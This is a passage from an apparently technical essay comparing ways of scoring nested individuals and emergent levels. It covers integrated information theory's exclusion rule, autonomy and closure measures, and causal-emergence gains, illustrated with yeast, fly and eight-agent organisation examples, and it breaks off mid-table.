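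The smallest system, a pair of units, shows where the increase comes from. Each unit switches on with probability 0.95 if both are on, 0.06 if only the other is on, and 0.05 otherwise. Both are now off. The pair scores about 0.14 before any cut, but the weakest cut removes only 0.005, because each unit hardly affects the other while both are off. The merged pair is a single unit, so there is nothing to cut and all its information counts.

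The score also depends on the choice of weights. The 0.788 comes from setting the merged unit on and off equally often, as in the 2013 theory, although "on" covers only one of the four fine states and "off" covers three. Weighting the four fine states equally, to meet Aaronson's objection to effective information, would lower the merged unit's score to about 0.36, but the coarse grain would still score much higher than the fine grain.

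It doesn't win under a newer definition of φs. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, argue that a system that can only do one thing next makes no difference to itself, however reliably it does it. They therefore add an upper limit to the score:

φs ≤ −log₂ p(s′ | s)

The limit is 0 when the next state is certain. A similar limit applies to causes. Now a single unit that keeps its present state with probability p has its highest φs, 0.427, when p is 0.744. Its φs is 0 if it always keeps its state.

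The merged pair in the smallest system stays off with probability 0.997, which limits its φs to about 0.004. The two separate units now have a higher φs, at 0.005. When Mayner and colleagues varied the noise, the merged pair had the higher φs only if each unit's probability of switching on while both were off was above 0.096. Marshall and Tononi co-wrote both papers, which came out in the same month. Which grain belongs to the conscious subject thus depends on how deterministic the units are and on which paper's formula one uses.

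### Time steps in the fly brain

IIT also selects a grain in time. Marshall and colleagues suggest that if the units of human consciousness are small columns of neurons, each might update about every 30 milliseconds, roughly the shortest gap people can perceive between two events. A faster change, or one that didn't switch any unit from one state to the other, would affect the brain but not the experience.

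Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, looked for such a time step in electrical recordings from 15 sites across the brains of 13 fruit flies, both awake and under anaesthetic. To keep the calculation manageable, they scored two sites at a time, using the older measure from the third version of IIT, and classed each site's voltage as above or below its median.

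They lengthened the time step either by comparing readings that were further apart or by averaging the voltage over longer periods. They first tried both methods on a simulated system whose two parts affect each other after a delay of ten steps. Integration was highest at ten steps with either method.

In the flies, integration tended to fall as the time step grew longer with the first method and to rise with the second, whether the flies were awake or anaesthetised. Neither method showed a peak in integration at an intermediate step. The ratio of the waking score to the anaesthetised score did peak, at about 5 milliseconds, but only with the first method. Leung and Tsuchiya wondered whether irregular delays or unrecorded parts of the brain had hidden a peak in the scores. But when they added irregular delays and an unrecorded third part to the simulation, integration still peaked at ten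 steps.

This is weak evidence that integration peaks at a particular time step. IIT predicts a peak in integration itself, not in a ratio between two conditions, and the ratio's peak disappeared when the researchers lengthened the step in a different way. But analyzing pairs of recording sites falls far short of the full search that IIT requires, so the missing peak isn't strong evidence against the theory either.

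### Rings that beat all their parts

Researchers usually calculate φs by computer, which is practical for systems of up to about a dozen units. These calculations leave open whether a large system can have a higher φs than any of its parts. In *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, Mayeux (2026) proved that some can, with no upper limit on their size. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the result. Mayeux chose the statements to prove, and language models wrote most of the formal proofs.

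The systems are rings of N units, each either on or off. At every step, a unit switches on if an odd number of the three units consisting of itself and its next two clockwise neighbours are on, and switches off otherwise. Mayeux proved that if N is at least 8 and not divisible by 3, the whole ring has a higher φs than any part of it in every state, because the ring's φs is at least 4 and every part's is less than 4.

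In the proof, a unit's state depends on whether the total of its inputs is odd or even, so replacing even one input with noise makes the state random. The unit's probability of reaching the right state falls from 1 to one half, which counts as a loss of exactly 1. The loss from a cut is therefore the number of units that lose an input.

In a ring of eight units, a cut that affects one unit crosses 7 possible connections, a loss of 0.143 per connection. The loss per connection is at least 0.125 for a cut that affects two units and at least 0.114 for one that affects three. But a cut that divides the ring into three arcs can cross 36 possible connections while removing an input from only four units, a loss of 0.111 per connection. The weakest cut must therefore affect at least four units, so the ring's φs is at least 4.

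Removing one unit makes the rest of the ring easier to cut, because the unit that took input from it has one input fewer to lose. One can divide the remaining units roughly in half so that only one of them loses an input. For the seven units left from a ring of eight, this division keeps φs to 3.5 or less. Mayeux's argument covers every other part in the same way.

The theorem shows that a large system can meet the exclusion condition, even without a central hub or a hierarchy. It doesn't show that the rings are conscious, which would follow only if IIT were true. The result could count against the theory, because many people will find it hard to believe that a ring of 40 switches following an odd-or-even rule has any experience at all. Mayeux also proved that when all 40 units are on, Φ, a separate total that IIT treats as the quantity of consciousness, exceeds 10⁴⁶. Barrett and colleagues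 warn against simply equating a higher Φ with more consciousness, but on their reading, too, a complex is conscious.

The theorem also has limits within IIT. It treats the ring as the whole world, so nothing larger competes with it, and it doesn't cover coarser grains. It also uses the 2023 definition of φs, without Mayner, Marshall and Tononi's new limit. Under that limit, the whole ring and all its parts would score 0 because the rings are completely deterministic, so none would be a complex.

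### Ties

Under the exclusion postulate, only the system with the most integrated information among overlapping systems is conscious, but two of them can have exactly the same amount. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* raises the case of a brain that scores equally whether its units are taken to be neurons or whole lobes. The postulate alone can't determine which of these levels has the experience.

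The 2022 paper by Marshall and colleagues gives a rule for ties. If overlapping systems tie for the highest score, neither is definite, so they exclude each other and the search continues without them. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but the system that exists may no longer be the one that exists the most. Suppose that A2 exchanges signals with A1 and B1 in exactly the same way. By symmetry, the pair A1 and A2 must have the same φs as the pair A2 and B1. If those two pairs have the highest scores, the rule removes both, and the three agents together could then become the complex, despite having a lower φs than either pair.

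The definition in *Intrinsic units* rules this out because it requires a complex to have more integrated information than every system that overlaps it. Under that definition, none of the three agents would belong to any complex. Strengthening the link between A1 and A2 even very slightly could then make that pair a subject.

Exact ties are probably a minor problem in practice because, as a defender of IIT can reply, they almost never happen in anything as irregular as a brain. Near-ties raise a more serious problem, and they are common wherever scores vary smoothly.

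### Subjects that vanish

In the smallest of the merged systems, each unit switches on with probability 0.06 if only the other is on, and 0.05 if both are off. If someone reduces the 0.06 to 0.05, neither unit makes any difference to the other while both are off, so a cut between them changes nothing and the pair's φs falls from 0.005 to 0. Under the rules of *Intrinsic units*, the two then no longer qualify as one merged unit. Changing two probabilities by one percentage point has therefore eliminated a subject with a φs of 0.788, and nothing replaces it because each unit alone also has a φs of 0.

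Sometimes several subjects replace one. Mayner and colleagues varied the noise in a system of six units. When the units responded to one another reliably enough, all six formed one complex. Below that level of reliability, the system split into complexes of two units each. φs may change only slightly at such a threshold, but the number of subjects changes abruptly.

Barrett and colleagues accept that something like this happens constantly in IIT. φs depends on a system's current state, so the exact patches of matter that are conscious typically shift from one moment to the next. This is easy to accept if the border of a person's consciousness moves by a few neurons, but harder if the competing system is much larger than the person.

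Marshall and colleagues use exclusion to explain why individual brains are conscious but nations are not. This assumes that a brain has a higher φs than the nation it belongs to, which nobody has measured. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers have never calculated Φ for any real physical system, and that the figures they report for brains come from proxies, not approximations. Exclusion also implies that if people ever became so closely connected that the nation's φs exceeded that of its members' brains, every citizen would stop being conscious at that moment, though they might go on talking and working much as before.

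Under this rule, whether a citizen has any experience would depend partly on how well millions of other people were connected, which is hard to reconcile with IIT's claim that an experience exists for itself. Albantakis and colleagues answer that if having the highest φs is the reason one system exists as a whole, it is also the reason the systems overlapping it don't. That answer is consistent, but it assumes that two overlapping systems can't both exist as wholes, which is the point in dispute.

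The objection is even stronger for someone who wants to identify individuals in an organisation and has no theory of consciousness to defend. Suppose that a team has a φs of 0.142 and its department has 0.141. Under exclusion, the team is an individual and the department is not. If the department's score rises by 0.002, the verdict reverses, even though the team works exactly as before. Someone who kept both scores would see two groups that are about equally integrated, while someone who recorded only the group with the higher score would report that one individual had disappeared and another had appeared.

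## Scoring nested boundaries by how well they predict their own future

Krakauer and colleagues set out the information theory of individuality in a 2014 preprint and revised it for a journal in 2020. Under this theory, a team and its department can both count as individuals, each to its own degree. They point out that biologists already think of cells as individuals to varying degrees, since a blood cell acts more independently than a neuron.

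### Dividing the credit for a prediction

Let S be the present state of the candidate system, E the present state of its environment, and S′ the system's next state. S and E together give I(S, E; S′) bits of information about S′. Some of that information may be available from either of them, so someone has to decide which one gets the credit. If the system gets it, the total divides into

I(S, E; S′) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)

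The first term is autonomy, written A\*. The second is non-closure, written nC, which is how much the environment adds to the prediction once the system's own state is known. A system with an nC of 0 is informationally closed. If the environment gets the credit instead, the same total divides into

I(S, E; S′) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

Here the second term is another measure of autonomy, written A, which is how much the system adds once the environment's state is known. Since both sums have the same total,

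A\* − A = I(S′; E) − nC

This difference is called non-trivial informational closure (NTIC). It is high when the environment strongly predicts what the system will do next, but the system's own state already contains that information. A system can therefore be closed without being isolated. For example, if a plant uses an internal clock to open its leaves at dawn, both the sunrise and the clock predict the opening.

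The measures are easiest to tell apart in extreme cases. Suppose an agent's environment is a single partner, and each of the two is busy or idle with equal probability.

| What determines whether the agent is busy next | A\* | A | nC | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own state, which is unrelated to its partner's | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Its own state, which always matches its partner's | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
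| Its partner's state, which is unrelated to its own | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the two unrelated states differ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the last case, neither state predicts anything alone, but the two together predict the outcome perfectly. The journal version calls such information complementary, or synergistic. The other three rows show information that is unique to the system, shared, and unique to the environment. Real systems mix all four kinds, and researchers disagree about how to measure each part of a mixture, but the four scores in the table don't depend on settling that disagreement.

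### Organisms, colonies and vortices

In the journal version, Krakauer and colleagues use the name "organismal individuality" for A\*, "colonial individuality" for A and "environmentally determined individuality" for nC. An organism carries information about its surroundings that it has inherited or learned, so the organismal measure includes shared information. Many microbes carry little such information and regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings, so the colonial measure leaves out shared information and includes complementary information. Environmentally determined individuality covers things like the vortices that a temperature gradient produces in a fluid.

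It seems better to treat nC as a measure of dependence than as a kind of individuality. An agent that only copies its partner gets the full 1 bit, and according to the preprint, a high nC is a sign that someone has chosen the wrong unit.

The preprint also uses the other measures differently. In it, each organism is expected to have a high A and its colony a high NTIC, so that both can qualify. Suppose that each day is equally likely to be wet or dry, and that each of ten ants independently settles into one of two states, matching the weather 70 per cent of the time. Nothing changes until the next day. From one hour to the next, an ant has an A of 0.88 bits and an NTIC of 0.12 bits, because most of the information that predicts its state is not shared with the weather. The colony's NTIC is 0.68 bits, because the states of ten ants together reveal much more about the weather than one ant's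 state does.

The colony's A, at 8.8 bits, is also higher than the ant's. Member and colony can both qualify if each measure has its own threshold, but the ant doesn't score higher than the colony on either measure. The preprint's explanation is also confusing because it associates high NTIC with synergy between a system and its environment, although synergy lowers NTIC in the preprint's own formula, as in the last row of the table. Anyone who reports that a group is a "colonial individual" should therefore say which measure they used.

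### Growing the boundary

In the preprint, Krakauer and colleagues propose finding an individual's boundary by starting with a small system, moving one variable at a time from the environment into it, and recalculating autonomy and non-closure. If autonomy rises and non-closure falls, the variable probably belongs inside. The individual is the largest set reached before additions stop improving the prediction. They expect that adding an animal's metabolism to its movements would improve the prediction, while adding a second animal's limbs probably wouldn't.

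But autonomy measures how well the enlarged system predicts everything inside it, including the new limbs. A limb's position now says a lot about its position a moment later, so adding the limbs will usually raise the score. The authors' own algebra shows the problem. If ΔS is the added part, then

new A\* = old A\* + I(ΔS′; S | S′) + I(S′, ΔS′; ΔS | S)

Neither added term can be negative, so autonomy can't fall, and A can't either. The journal version concludes that these measures can't find precise boundaries without a penalty for size, and says that finding the best division was not its aim.

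Choosing the boundary with the highest raw score can fail badly when it groups unrelated things. A unit that is on or off and keeps its state with probability 0.9 has an autonomy of 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Ten such units that never affect one another have 5.31 bits together, so this rule would count the whole group as the individual rather than any single unit.

The eight agents who share one task do affect one another. A candidate's state specifies which member, if any, has the task. The scores below come from starting with A1 and adding, at each step, the agent that raises autonomy most.

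| Agents inside the boundary | A\* (bits) | A\* per agent | nC (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.103 |
| Team A | 0.366 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
| Team A and B1 | 0.441 | 0.147 | 0.133 |
| Teams A and B (one department) | 0.890 | 0.222 | 0 |
| Teams A and B, and C1 | 0.906 | 0.181 | 0.041 |
| Teams A, B and C | 1.066 | 0.178 | 0 |
| All eight | 1.066 | 0.133 | 0 |

Autonomy stops rising once three teams are inside the boundary, so under the stopping rule the individual consists of teams A, B and C. Adding team D doesn't raise autonomy because there is only one task, and team D must have it if the other three teams don't. A search that started in team D would have left out team A or team B instead. A manager wouldn't recognise either group of three as a unit of the organisation.

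### Repairing the score

One possible repair is to require closure. This works fairly well in the eight-agent example, since the department is the first boundary in the table with an nC of 0. But in the heap, every unit and every combination of units is closed, so all 1,023 candidates pass.

Requiring a high NTIC would exclude the heap, which scores 0, but also any single unit that runs entirely by itself. It would admit some odd candidates too, such as the counter of random outcomes that Biehl and Kanai (2020) studied in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*. For a fair coin, their formula gives the counter an NTIC of 0.5 bits after two tosses, 1.7 after ten and about 3.4 after a hundred, and the score grows without limit. Yet the counter never becomes closed, because every toss adds 1 bit that can't be predicted from the tally. A high score is reasonable evidence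 that something is modelling its environment, since the tally is all one needs to estimate the coin's bias, but much weaker evidence that it is an individual.

A penalty on size gives the stepwise search a stopping point, but someone has to choose the penalty. Of the boundaries in the table, the department scores best at 0.1 bits per agent, while teams A, B and C together score best at 0.05. Adding one agent at a time can also end the search too early. With a penalty of 0.1, the search would stop at team A, because B1 adds only 0.075 bits and the large gain comes when B2 is added too. In the heap, any penalty below 0.531 bits per unit favours all ten units, and any higher penalty rules out even a single one.

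Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, suggests that a penalty could be based on the measurement and computing a description requires. Describing a system in terms of larger entities takes less of both, so a group can count as an individual if treating it as one allows predictions with less work and a tolerable loss of accuracy. But whether a group counts then depends partly on how much measurement and computing the observer can do and how much error they will tolerate. Bourrat accepts this and calls the account pragmatic.

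Another approach tests whether a new part, ΔS, improves the prediction of the existing system, S, as measured by I(S′; ΔS | S). Unrelated units add nothing to this score, so the procedure never collects them into a heap. But it can include anything that influences the system, even if the system doesn't influence it back. If sunlight helped to predict a plant's growth, the procedure would count the sun as part of the plant.

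Integration tests compare the whole with its parts. The simplest subtracts the parts' separate autonomies from that of the whole:

integration = I(X; X′) − Σ I(Xᵢ; Xᵢ′)

X is the state of the whole and Xᵢ is the state of part i. The heap scores exactly 0. The score can turn negative when the parts carry the same information, so a corrected version adds back the smallest amount of information that any part's present state gives about any part's next state. With that correction, team A scores 0.313 bits above its two members, the department scores 0.172 bits above its two teams, and the whole organisation scores 0 above its two departments. φs is a similar but stricter test, because it uses the system's weakest cut.

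Of these repairs, integration deals with the heap best, and it still allows individuals at two nested levels. Its weakness is that one part's behaviour can be used to predict another's even when the two don't interact. Bourrat describes separate cells that all swim towards the same patch of food and so appear to move as one organism. He suggests checking whether the grouping also works for other traits, such as the cells' response to light, and whether it still works after accounting for the environment.

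### Groups of species and swimming cells

The largest test of the theory so far is a simulation by Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), reported in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*. They ran an ecosystem model 10,000 times at each of several mutation rates. Species in the model help or harm one another, and mutants start new species. The researchers measured A\*, which is how well the populations in a group predicted their own next values, and divided it by the number of species.

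At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher per species than single species did, and groups of five or six scored highest. Near the mutation rate at which stable populations disappear, single species scored highest. When the researchers gave all interactions the same strength, no organisation appeared above the level of pairs.

Dividing by size can raise a group's score even when its members are unconnected. If someone adds an unrelated unit with 1 bit of autonomy to one with 0.531, the average rises to 0.766. Rajpal and colleagues reduced this risk by ranking groups by population, so that they compared similar species at each size. The result from the version with equal interactions also suggests that the pattern of interactions matters. But the scores are averages over many groups, so they indicate which sizes tend to hold together, not which particular groups are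 individuals.

Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026), in *Community First Theory*, measured NTIC in living cells. They tracked 105 *Tetrahymena*, single-celled swimmers, while founders in small chambers divided into groups of up to eight. The system was one cell's kinetic energy, and the environment was the average kinetic energy of its siblings. They called a cell information-closed if it was correlated with its siblings but its NTIC was close to 0. About 1 per cent of cells were information-closed soon after division, 27 per cent in mid-life and 13 per cent shortly before dividing again. The researchers conclude that individuality emerges from the community.

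This definition of closure differs from that of Krakauer and colleagues, who require an nC of 0. Ikegami and colleagues reject that requirement because a cell can meet it simply by being isolated. Their alternative is hard to interpret, since NTIC is also about 0 when shared and complementary information cancel out. They also put cells in this class when NTIC didn't clearly differ from shuffled data, so a weak effect could look like none. In mid-life, a cell's own state gave 0.94 bits about its next state on average, while its siblings' states gave 0.05. Subtracting the average NTIC of about 0.03 from the siblings' 0.05 leaves an nC of roughly 0.02 bits. Most of these cells were therefore probably close to closed by the original definition, whichever class they were in.

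### Levels that run like software

A level of detail can also be closed, meaning that someone who knows its past can predict its future as well as someone who knows every finer detail. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares such levels to software. When a program computes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, whatever the individual electrons in the computer are doing.

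They proved that a level closed for prediction is also closed for control, provided the description of the system leaves out no influences. Someone who can set only the coarse state then has as much control over the level's future as someone who can also set the details. One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers, where a randomly chosen molecule may switch chambers at each step. To predict how many molecules will be in each chamber, one needs only the present numbers, not which molecules are where.

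Closed levels can be nested. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker that moves at random around a network made of tightly connected clusters. The walker's current cluster forms one closed level, and the size of that cluster can form another. In the eight-agent example, teams and departments are both closed levels. The probability that a task goes to a given team next depends only on which team has it now, and the same is true of departments.

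*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) defines an emergent level as one that is closed. That seems too broad, because pure noise is closed too. Suppose we describe the eight agents only by whether the task is with the first or second member of a team. If both are always equally likely next, finer detail can't improve the prediction, but knowing which member has the task now doesn't help either. McKenzie has a related doubt, finding it unclear how closure connects to novelty, another common way to define emergence.

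Rosas and colleagues deal with noise by finding each level's ε-machine, the simplest machine that predicts the level's future. It merges all pasts that lead to the same predictions. The first-or-second level needs only one state and counts as trivial. Because teammates have identical rows, agents and teams both need four states and count as one level of computation. Departments need two and count as another level. If agents were more likely to keep the task than to pass it to their teammate, they would need eight states and become a separate level. ε-machines are hard to estimate from data on large systems.

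Even this method allows groupings that few people would choose. If teams A and C form one half of the organisation and teams B and D form the other, the task stays in the same half with probability 0.825, whichever team has it, so the two halves form a nontrivial closed level. But the groups in a closed level don't necessarily have closed boundaries. Treated as one candidate individual, teams A and C have 0.663 bits of autonomy and an nC of 0.036, compared with 0.890 bits and 0 for a department.

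## Reading a system whose scores peak at several levels

A search for the highest-scoring level also produces a score for every other level, and those scores can have more than one peak. A level can score higher than all the levels that closely resemble it but lower than a quite different one. Someone who keeps only the highest-scoring level misses these lesser peaks.

### Peaks in a model of dividing yeast

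In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018) found many such peaks in a model of fission yeast, a single-celled fungus. The model contains nine proteins that switch one another on and off as the cell divides. One protein, SK, starts the process but gets no signals back from the others, so any system that includes it has no integrated information. They therefore treated SK as part of the background and studied the other eight.

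They merged proteins into black boxes, taking the state of one member, the output, as the state of the whole group. Eight proteins, like eight agents, can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and each grouping allows an average of about ten choices of outputs. The researchers also lengthened the time step to two, three or four of the model's own steps, which gave 124,176 coarse systems. They scored each one using Φ from the third version of IIT, in eight of the states the model passes through during division. This Φ measures how much a cut changes all the causal relationships inside a system, so the figures aren't comparable with φs.

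Only 0.22 per cent of the results were above 0. Among these, the researchers looked for local maxima, systems with no higher-scoring neighbour. Two systems are neighbours if they differ by a single change, such as adding one protein, moving one protein to another group, or lengthening the time step by one.

Marshall and colleagues found 33 distinct local maxima. Most were temporary, lasting on average for 2.5 of the eight states. Five lasted through all eight: the original description of the model, one coarse system with a time step of three, and three with a time step of four. In each of the four coarse systems, the protein Slp1 was the output of one of the groups. They suggest that Slp1 may help to hold the cycle together over longer periods, which nobody could have seen by studying the proteins one step at a time. This prediction comes from a model made of on-off switches, and confirming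 it would take experiments on living yeast.

If a peak lasts from one state to the next, that is good evidence that it matters, because the method doesn't require peaks to last. A peak in a single state is much weaker evidence, because nearly all the candidates score 0 and a system needs very little integration to score higher than its neighbours.

### Three readings of the same scores

Peaks can appear at several levels because a circuit can do different things over different lengths of time. In a simple case, Marshall and colleagues connected three logic gates through six relays that each delay a signal by one step. The nine units together have a Φ of 0.25, but the three gates have a Φ of 1.875 over two steps when the relays are hidden inside black boxes. A relay alone doesn't determine the next gate's state, which also depends on the gate's other input. Once the relays are hidden, pairs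 of gates jointly determine the state of the third, and any cut disrupts all of these joint effects.

The researchers then built a circuit of 55 NOR gates, each of which switches on only if all its inputs are off. Over two steps, groups of these gates work as AND and OR gates. Over four steps, larger groups work as majority gates, which switch on if most of their inputs are on.

| Description | Units | Φ | Local maximum? | Higher than the finer levels in this table? |
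|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOR gates | 55 | 0.453 | yes | (finest level) |
| AND and OR gates | 20 | 0.080 | yes | no |
| Majority gates | 5 | 2.333 | yes | yes |

The many in-between groupings scored 0. In the two that the researchers describe, some parts took two steps to affect the rest and others took one or four, so no single time step captured all their effects.

If only the highest score counts, the majority gates are the only individuals in the table. A rule that accepts any level that scores higher than the finer ones also keeps the NOR gates, and a rule that accepts every local maximum keeps all three. Marshall and colleagues regard local maxima as natural levels for scientists to study, but only the highest one as a candidate for consciousness.

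The AND and OR gates are the hardest case. Their Φ is less than a fifth of the NOR gates' Φ, but an engineer would recognise them as a correct and useful description of the circuit. It seems reasonable to reject them if we want to know which level adds causal power, but wrong if we want to know which levels the circuit was built from.

### Crediting each level with its gain

The revised theory of causal emergence measures what each level adds. The 2013 version kept only one level, which Hoel attributes partly to habit in The Intrinsic Perspective's *I figured out how to engineer emergence*. He and his co-authors had been working on IIT, which always picks out the dominant level, and they carried that restriction over to a theory that didn't need it.

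In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) starts from the finest level, merges states step by step, and records how much effectiveness (EI as a share of its maximum) rises at each step. One of his systems has eight states, four of which have identical futures. Merging those four, one at a time, raises effectiveness from 0.66 to 1, and further merging does not increase it.

The order of merging can affect the result, so Hoel gives a rule for choosing it. The path starts at the finest level and ends at the level with the highest effectiveness, or at the most detailed of these if several tie. Hoel takes the longest such path on which every level predicts the same behaviour as the finest level.

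Even the longest path leaves out most of the possible groupings. Jansma and Hoel therefore extended the method to all of them:

1. List every way of grouping the states, and work out a transition table for each.
2. Calculate the effectiveness of each table.
3. For each grouping, find all the finer groupings that one could merge to produce it, and subtract the highest of their scores. The result is the gain. The finest level has nothing below it, so it keeps its whole score.
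4. Keep every grouping whose gain is above zero, or above a small threshold.

The remaining groupings make up the emergent hierarchy. Jansma and Hoel demonstrate the procedure on a system with five states. One is a source, two form a cycle, and two are sinks where the system ends up. Of the 52 possible groupings, five have a positive gain, including the one that keeps all five states separate. Grouping the states into source, cycle and sinks gives the largest gain, and most people would probably have chosen that grouping by eye.

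A level can have a positive gain without being a peak. If scores rise steadily from the finest level to the coarsest, every level has a positive gain, but the only peak is at the top. The AND and OR gates show the opposite case, since they form a peak but score less than the level below. They were scored by Φ, but the same thing can happen with effectiveness. Anyone who reports that a system has "several levels" should say whether they counted peaks or gains.

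### How widely the gains are spread

Hoel calls a system top-heavy if most of the gain comes from the coarsest levels and bottom-heavy if it comes from levels close to the finest. To measure how widely the gains are spread along a path, he divides each gain by their total to get a share, pᵢ, and takes the entropy of the shares:

emergent complexity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is 0 if one merger provides the whole gain and highest if every merger provides the same amount.

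Hoel compares two systems of eight states, each divided into two blocks of four. In the first, all the states in a block behave identically. The system's final effectiveness is 0.41, of which the finest level accounts for 0.14 and the last merger for 0.18, so the system is top-heavy. Its emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second system, one state in each block behaves differently from the other three, and the largest gain comes before the last merger. Hoel gives this system an emergent complexity of 2.56 bits. The figure in Hoel's 2025 preprint was 2.07 bits, which is still higher than the first system's.

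Going from eight states to two takes six mergers, so the highest possible emergent complexity is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. By the newer figure, the gains in the second system are almost perfectly even. They are also small, totaling 0.13 compared with about 0.27 in the first system, so the system with more emergent complexity has about half as much emergence. Six gains of 0.001 each would also reach the maximum, so emergent complexity is informative only when reported with the total gain.

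When there are many paths, Jansma and Hoel average this entropy over all of them. They also measure how much the gains differ among groupings with the same number of states. They call a hierarchy complex if its gains are spread across many degrees of coarseness and are uneven within each. Two of their eight-state systems are top-heavy and have similar path entropies, but the gains vary much more within each degree of coarseness in the system with separate source, cycle and sink modules.

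Jansma and Hoel then examined how these patterns change as a network grows, treating each node as a state and each link as a possible transition. Each new node linked to one existing node, and a parameter, α, set how much more likely it was to link to nodes that already had many links. At α = 1, this produces a scale-free network, with a few hubs and many nodes that have hardly any links.

Below α = 1, the gains were concentrated near the finest level. Well above it, they moved to the coarsest levels because most states led to the same hub. Complexity was highest near α = 1. The evidence for this pattern is limited, since each setting had five networks of 40 nodes and the complexity score multiplies two measures that the researchers chose themselves. Still, it suggests that one can shift the important levels of a system by changing how its parts connect, without designing those levels directly.

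### Systems built to have one emergent level

Jansma and Hoel also designed systems in which only one level above the finest has a positive gain, including some with 877 possible groupings. So the method doesn't find several levels in every system, and finding them is informative.

The construction relies on cycles. Eight states form two separate rings of four. Each state repeats with probability 0.2 and moves to the next state in its ring with probability 0.8.

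| Grouping | Effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Eight separate states | 0.759 |
| Two neighbours in one ring merged | 0.718 |
| One whole ring merged | 0.751 |
| Both whole rings merged | 1 |

Merging two neighbours blurs the order of the ring without removing the noise. Merging one ring removes its noise but leaves fewer states over which to spread the other ring's noise. The system becomes fully predictable only when both rings are merged, so that level gets the whole gain of 0.241.

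The test rejects almost all the levels someone could propose for these rings, which is evidence that pluralism doesn't have to accept every proposed level. The rings also show why a search shouldn't stop at the first loss of effectiveness. Someone who merged two neighbours, saw effectiveness fall and gave up would wrongly conclude that the system had no higher level.

### The eight agents again

In the eight-agent organisation, effectiveness is 0.355 for agents, 0.533 for teams and 0.714 for departments. If these are the only levels compared, teams gain 0.178 over agents and departments gain 0.181 over teams. These gains are almost equal, so emergent complexity is 1 bit, the maximum for two gains.

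But one could also merge one department and leave the other as two teams. This grouping has three states and an effectiveness of 0.557, so the gain for departments measured against it is 0.157 rather than 0.181. No other grouping finer than the departments does better. None of the 4,140 groupings has an EI above 1.066 bits, so those with four or more states can't have an effectiveness above 0.533. The other three-state groupings that split one department score less than 0.43.

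The gain for teams falls further. The best grouping below them merges the members of three teams and leaves the fourth pair separate. Its effectiveness is 0.440, so teams add only 0.093. The table follows one of the longest paths from agents to departments.

| What has been merged | States | Effectiveness | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0.355 | |
| Team A | 7 | 0.370 | 0.015 |
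| Teams A and C | 6 | 0.399 | 0.029 |
| Teams A, B and C | 5 | 0.440 | 0.041 |
| All four teams | 4 | 0.533 | 0.093 |
| All four teams, and one department | 3 | 0.557 | 0.024 |
| Both departments | 2 | 0.714 | 0.157 |

The total gain is still 0.359, but emergent complexity is now 2.13 bits out of a possible 2.58. The organisation hasn't changed, and the extra complexity comes from counting halfway stages, such as three teams and two loose agents, that wouldn't appear on an organisation chart.

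Other routes between the same two ends are less smooth. Suppose we merge team A, then team B, and then combine them into a department while the other four agents are still separate. Effectiveness rises from 0.355 to 0.387 and then drops to 0.333, below where it started. It rises to 0.400 when we merge team C, then to 0.557 and finally to 0.714. Hoel warns against stopping at a local maximum, and this route has one even with only eight agents.

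The full search also gives credit to groupings that are hard to defend. Suppose we keep teams A and B but divide the other department into its first members, C1 and D1, and its second members, C2 and D2. Whether a first or a second member holds the task has no effect on anything. Yet this grouping has an effectiveness of 0.445, 0.057 more than any finer grouping beneath it, because it replaces four noisy states with two. The test correctly detects that describing the four agents separately is wasteful, but it credits this grouping without comparing it with a better one, teams C and D.

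A threshold would remove some of these groupings, but it would have to be above 0.057 to remove this one and below 0.093 to keep the teams. Here we can set it to fit the answer we want, but we couldn't do that in an unfamiliar system, so the threshold is a weakness of the method itself.

The gains along a single path add up to the overall rise, but the gains across all the groupings don't have to. In the eight-agent example, the search assigns gains to the separate agents, the 15 ways of merging one or more teams, the two lopsided groupings and the departments. These 19 gains alone add up to 1.02, although the departments score only 0.714. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that their gains don't generally add up to the maximum and suggest that a different way of sharing out credit might fix this. Until then, it is safer to treat a gain as a comparison between a level and its nearest rival than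 as that level's share of the system's causal power.

### Larger systems and unknown tables

Jansma and Hoel assume that the researcher knows the complete transition table. In networks of 40 states, the largest they studied, they repeatedly merged whichever two groups gave the highest score, starting from several promising first mergers. This search can miss a level that can be reached only through low-scoring ones. They also left out Hoel's check on each grouping's predictions. They report that the check made no significant difference to their results, but they don't show the data.

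Hoel has proposed a shortcut that needs only the finest table and no search. It uses the table's singular values. In a symmetrical table, like that of the eight agents, these measure how well differences between groups of states survive one time step. The method ignores the first value because it is unrelated to the system's causal structure. Each remaining value counts as a contribution if it is above the average of those remaining. Hoel's top-heavy system has one contribution (0.61), and the more complex system has three (0.489, 0.06 and 0.06).

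For the eight agents, the difference between departments has a value of 0.90, the difference between teams in each department 0.65, and each of the four differences between teammates 0. Subtracting the average, 0.314, leaves three positive contributions: 0.586 for the division into departments, and 0.336 for the division of each department into teams. The shortcut finds exactly the divisions on the organisation chart and none of the halfway stages. But it estimates the total gain as 0.586, well above the 0.359 from comparing the levels directly, so it seems better suited to suggesting which levels to score than to scoring them.

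### A near-tie between teams and departments

Now suppose the teams become more self-contained. Tasks go to the sister team less often, but the chance that a task goes to the other department stays at 5 per cent.

| Own team | Sister team | Other department | Effectiveness, teams | Effectiveness, departments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.533 | 0.714 |
| 91% | 4% | 5% | 0.712 | 0.714 |
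| 91.5% | 3.5% | 5% | 0.724 | 0.714 |

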